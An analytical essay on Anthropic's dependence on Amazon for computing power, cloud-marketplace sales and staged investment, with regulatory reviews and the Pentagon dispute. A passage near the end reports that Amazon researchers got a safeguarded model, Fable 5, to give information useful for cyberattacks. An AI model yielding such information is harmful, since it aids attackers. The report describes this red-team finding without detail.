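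The FTC turned its attention to Anthropic again in the summer of 2026, when it opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The reported concern is harm from the companies' technology, not their investors' rights.

### Cleared, but not found independent

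The CMA decided only that it had no power to review Amazon's investment. Headlines in September 2024 said that it had cleared the deal, which suggested that it had weighed Amazon's influence and found it acceptable. Anthropic could claim more after the Google case, because the CMA had reached a conclusion about Google's influence, which it had not done for Amazon. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic's spokesperson welcomed the CMA's "conclusion that Google does not have material influence over Anthropic".

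A finding of no material influence would have only partly supported Anthropic's claim to be independent. The CMA's test concerns a company's behaviour in the marketplace, so a regulator could find that an investor does not influence prices or product strategy without examining whether the company tests its models for as long as it would without the investment. The FTC's questions about product launches were closer to that issue, but its staff published no finding on whether Amazon had changed any decision at Anthropic.

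Both reviews also concern an early stage of the relationship. The CMA decided the Amazon case when the investment stood at $4 billion, and the FTC's company documents date from September 2024 or earlier. The CMA said it had no jurisdiction over Google's partnership "in its current form", which left it free to look again if the terms changed. Three days after the Google decision, Anthropic announced its second $4 billion deal with Amazon.

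## Dependence on Amazon for computing power, sales and capital

A supplier without voting rights can still influence a company's decisions by setting the terms for something the company needs, controlling one of its sales channels, or releasing money in stages. Amazon can do all three to Anthropic, and the sums involved are much larger than when the CMA and the FTC examined the partnership.

### Computing power

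Anthropic needs huge numbers of specialised chips to train its models and run them for customers. When chips are scarce, it has to delay some of its plans, so Amazon could affect them by delivering late or serving another customer first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may favour their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

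AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud provider in 2023 and its primary training partner in 2024. The FTC's study listed a publicly reported commitment by Anthropic to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic committed at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. That is more than 27 times the earlier figure, though the two may cover periods of different lengths.

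Anthropic must pay Amazon the full $110 billion even if it uses less capacity, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. So Anthropic can't gain much by threatening to take this business elsewhere. The contract also binds Amazon, which risks losing a very large customer if it doesn't deliver. Amazon probably has more leverage over what Anthropic wants beyond the contract, such as extra capacity in a shortage.

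It is harder to establish whether Amazon has ever used its money to get its chips adopted. The Information's account of the 2024 round, relayed by GeekWire, suggests that it did. Anthropic's announcement partly supports this account, because it disclosed the new $4 billion together with the plan to train future models on Amazon's chips. But it doesn't show that Amazon made the money conditional on using the chips. Anthropic had already agreed in 2023 to use them, so it may have wanted more anyway.

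Anthropic also has other large suppliers. Its $110 billion commitment to Amazon is about 12% of the $895.4 billion it has committed to computing and infrastructure. Its minimum commitment to Google is larger, at $121.3 billion, and covers a shorter period, from April 2026 to July 2033. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft is $44.9 billion. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, found that more of the spending was going to Google's chips and to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, than to Amazon.

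This is good evidence that Amazon alone couldn't shut Anthropic down, but weaker evidence that Anthropic could replace Amazon quickly. Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, and a large site that Anthropic is leasing in Kentucky won't be ready until late 2027 at the earliest, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A contract for chips in 2028 wouldn't help much if Amazon's chips became unavailable next month.

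### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Many businesses buy Claude through their accounts with cloud companies, which keep a fee. Sales through these cloud marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, as Lichtenberg reported from the prospectus. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was about $33 billion, so nearly $15 billion came through the marketplaces.

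The 44% covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft together. Lichtenberg doesn't give a separate figure for Amazon, so 44% is an upper limit on Amazon's share.

Reuters obtained an earlier draft of the prospectus with figures for Amazon and Google alone, which *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) summarised. The two companies' platforms brought in 32% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025. Since the 2026 figure also includes Microsoft, the combined share of Amazon and Google seems to have fallen by at least three percentage points. Anthropic may be depending slightly less on these two sellers, even as the amount they sell grows rapidly.

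Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales. The two companies also handled collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of that year. Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay in collection could hurt its cash flow, even where it had its own contract with the customer.

Anthropic keeps some control over these sales because it sets the prices and provides the service. But the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and they decide how hard to promote Claude. Amazon also sells its own Nova models to the same customers. In a dispute, Amazon could leave Claude on Bedrock and have its sales staff recommend other models.

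### Money released in stages

In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion and agreed to put in up to $20 billion more. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money. Other investors had bought shares at a $380 billion valuation in February, and some had since offered to invest at more than $800 billion. Amazon therefore got its shares at less than half the price others seemed willing to pay. One plausible reason is that Anthropic badly needed computing power, which most other investors couldn't supply.

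Google agreed to a larger investment the same month, with $10 billion upfront and $30 billion to follow, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon and Google attached different conditions to the later payments.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at once in 2026 | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Further funding agreed | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion |
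| Main condition | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Anthropic reaches revenue targets |
| Still available after the listing | About $15 billion | $10 billion |

Most of Amazon's further funding is a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity, as Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report. The phrase "commercial milestones" in Amazon's announcement could instead suggest that Anthropic had to earn the money by selling more. The facility lasts until 30 months after the listing. Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later share sales.

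These terms explain the $15 billion in the table. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by the time of the listing: the original $8 billion, the $5 billion from April and another $5 billion. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported that Amazon's July accounts showed $15 billion left on the facility. These figures are consistent if Amazon had used its option and Anthropic hadn't yet drawn on the facility.

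A delay at Amazon's data centres could hold up both chips and money, which is a weakness for Anthropic. But Amazon's funding facility doesn't appear to penalise Anthropic for selling less. Google's terms come closer to the pressure critics feared in 2023. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for more safety testing, it might miss a revenue target and lose access to some of Google's money. How serious this risk is remains hard to judge because Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity figures in the contracts it filed, as Rijo reported.

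The listing made both sources of money less important. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering. This purchase counted towards Google's promised funding, so Anthropic received that amount without having to meet the remaining conditions. Amazon didn't take part in that sale. With so much cash, Anthropic could now do without Amazon's remaining $15 billion far more easily than without its chips.

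### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It also warns that the cloud companies may learn things about its operations that help them build competing products.

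Most of the warning describes Anthropic's existing relationships with the partners, and the sales and spending figures support that description. The warning isn't evidence that Amazon has abused its position, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in a prospectus. Shareholders may sue over one that was left out.

These roles also reinforce each other. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, pointed out that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment, this would affect both Anthropic's revenue and its funding. A company with separate investors, suppliers and distributors could fall out with one and still rely on the others.

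Lina Khan, who started the FTC's inquiry as its chair, made a similar criticism in the week of the listing. Lichtenberg reported that she told Axios the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported that she wanted to know whether such companies demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for investing. Amazon obtained a very large spending commitment in the same month as it agreed to invest up to $25 billion, but it did not obtain a board seat or exclusivity.

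### Amazon's reliance on Anthropic

Amazon would also lose a great deal if the partnership failed. It valued its Anthropic holding at $190.4 billion in June 2026 and, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. At the listing price of $83, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion, and converting all its remaining notes would have added about $128 billion.

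Anthropic also matters to Amazon's chip business. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon wants to sell these chips as an alternative to Nvidia's, and would find that harder if its best-known customer left. Sean calculated that Anthropic's commitment equals about 19% of the future business AWS customers have signed up for.

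Amazon may also be unable to keep using Claude without Anthropic. While Khan was at the FTC, The Information reported that Amazon and Google had no access to the weights of Anthropic's models, the numbers a company would need to run or copy them independently. It concluded that Anthropic was much more independent of its investors than OpenAI was of Microsoft, which had access to GPT-4's weights.

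All this makes it unlikely that Amazon would deliberately do Anthropic serious harm, but it is less reassuring about everyday disagreements. Anthropic's spending with Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, which Cape Fear Advisors puts at 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. Amazon could withstand slower growth at Anthropic much more easily than Anthropic could withstand a sudden loss of computing power.

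### Has Amazon applied pressure?

There is no publicly documented case of Amazon using its chips, marketplace or money to make Anthropic change a decision about safety, a model release or policy. Zinner similarly points out that having contractual rights doesn't show that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic. The reported push over chips in 2024 was about technology, and the evidence for it is indirect. Private pressure could easily leave no public record, so the lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that there was no such pressure.

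In 2026, the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over safeguards on the company's AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, according to a Semafor report that Fortune cited in March. Jassy also met Dario Amodei around that time.

Some investors disliked Amodei's hard line and tried to calm the dispute, but there is no report that Jassy asked him to give way. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) described a letter expressing concern about the department's decision from an industry group that includes Amazon. Amazon seems to have avoided openly fighting the government on Anthropic's behalf, which may have left Anthropic more isolated but is different from pressing it to drop its safeguards.

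The second event had a much clearer effect on Anthropic's products. In June, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5, a newly released version of Anthropic's Mythos model with added safeguards, used it to obtain information that could help with cyberattacks. Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the results. *Amazon CEO reportedly raised Anthropic model concerns before government crackdown* (2026) relays this account from the Wall Street Journal. The government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both models worldwide.

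Accounts differ on how much Amazon contributed to the US government's crackdown. Herrera and Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Amazon "sparked" it almost by accident. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also listed fears about cyberattacks and unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Amazon said that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

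Amazon's warning contributed to the withdrawal of two models, a larger effect than any known use of its consultation rights has had. But the warning had this effect through the government, and a rival with no stake in Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 and given the same warning. The warning also encouraged caution, whereas critics of the investment had mostly feared that Amazon would push Anthropic to release models too soon. Amazon's motives may have been mixed because it competes with Anthropic, but it also stood to lose Bedrock sales and some of the value of its stake.
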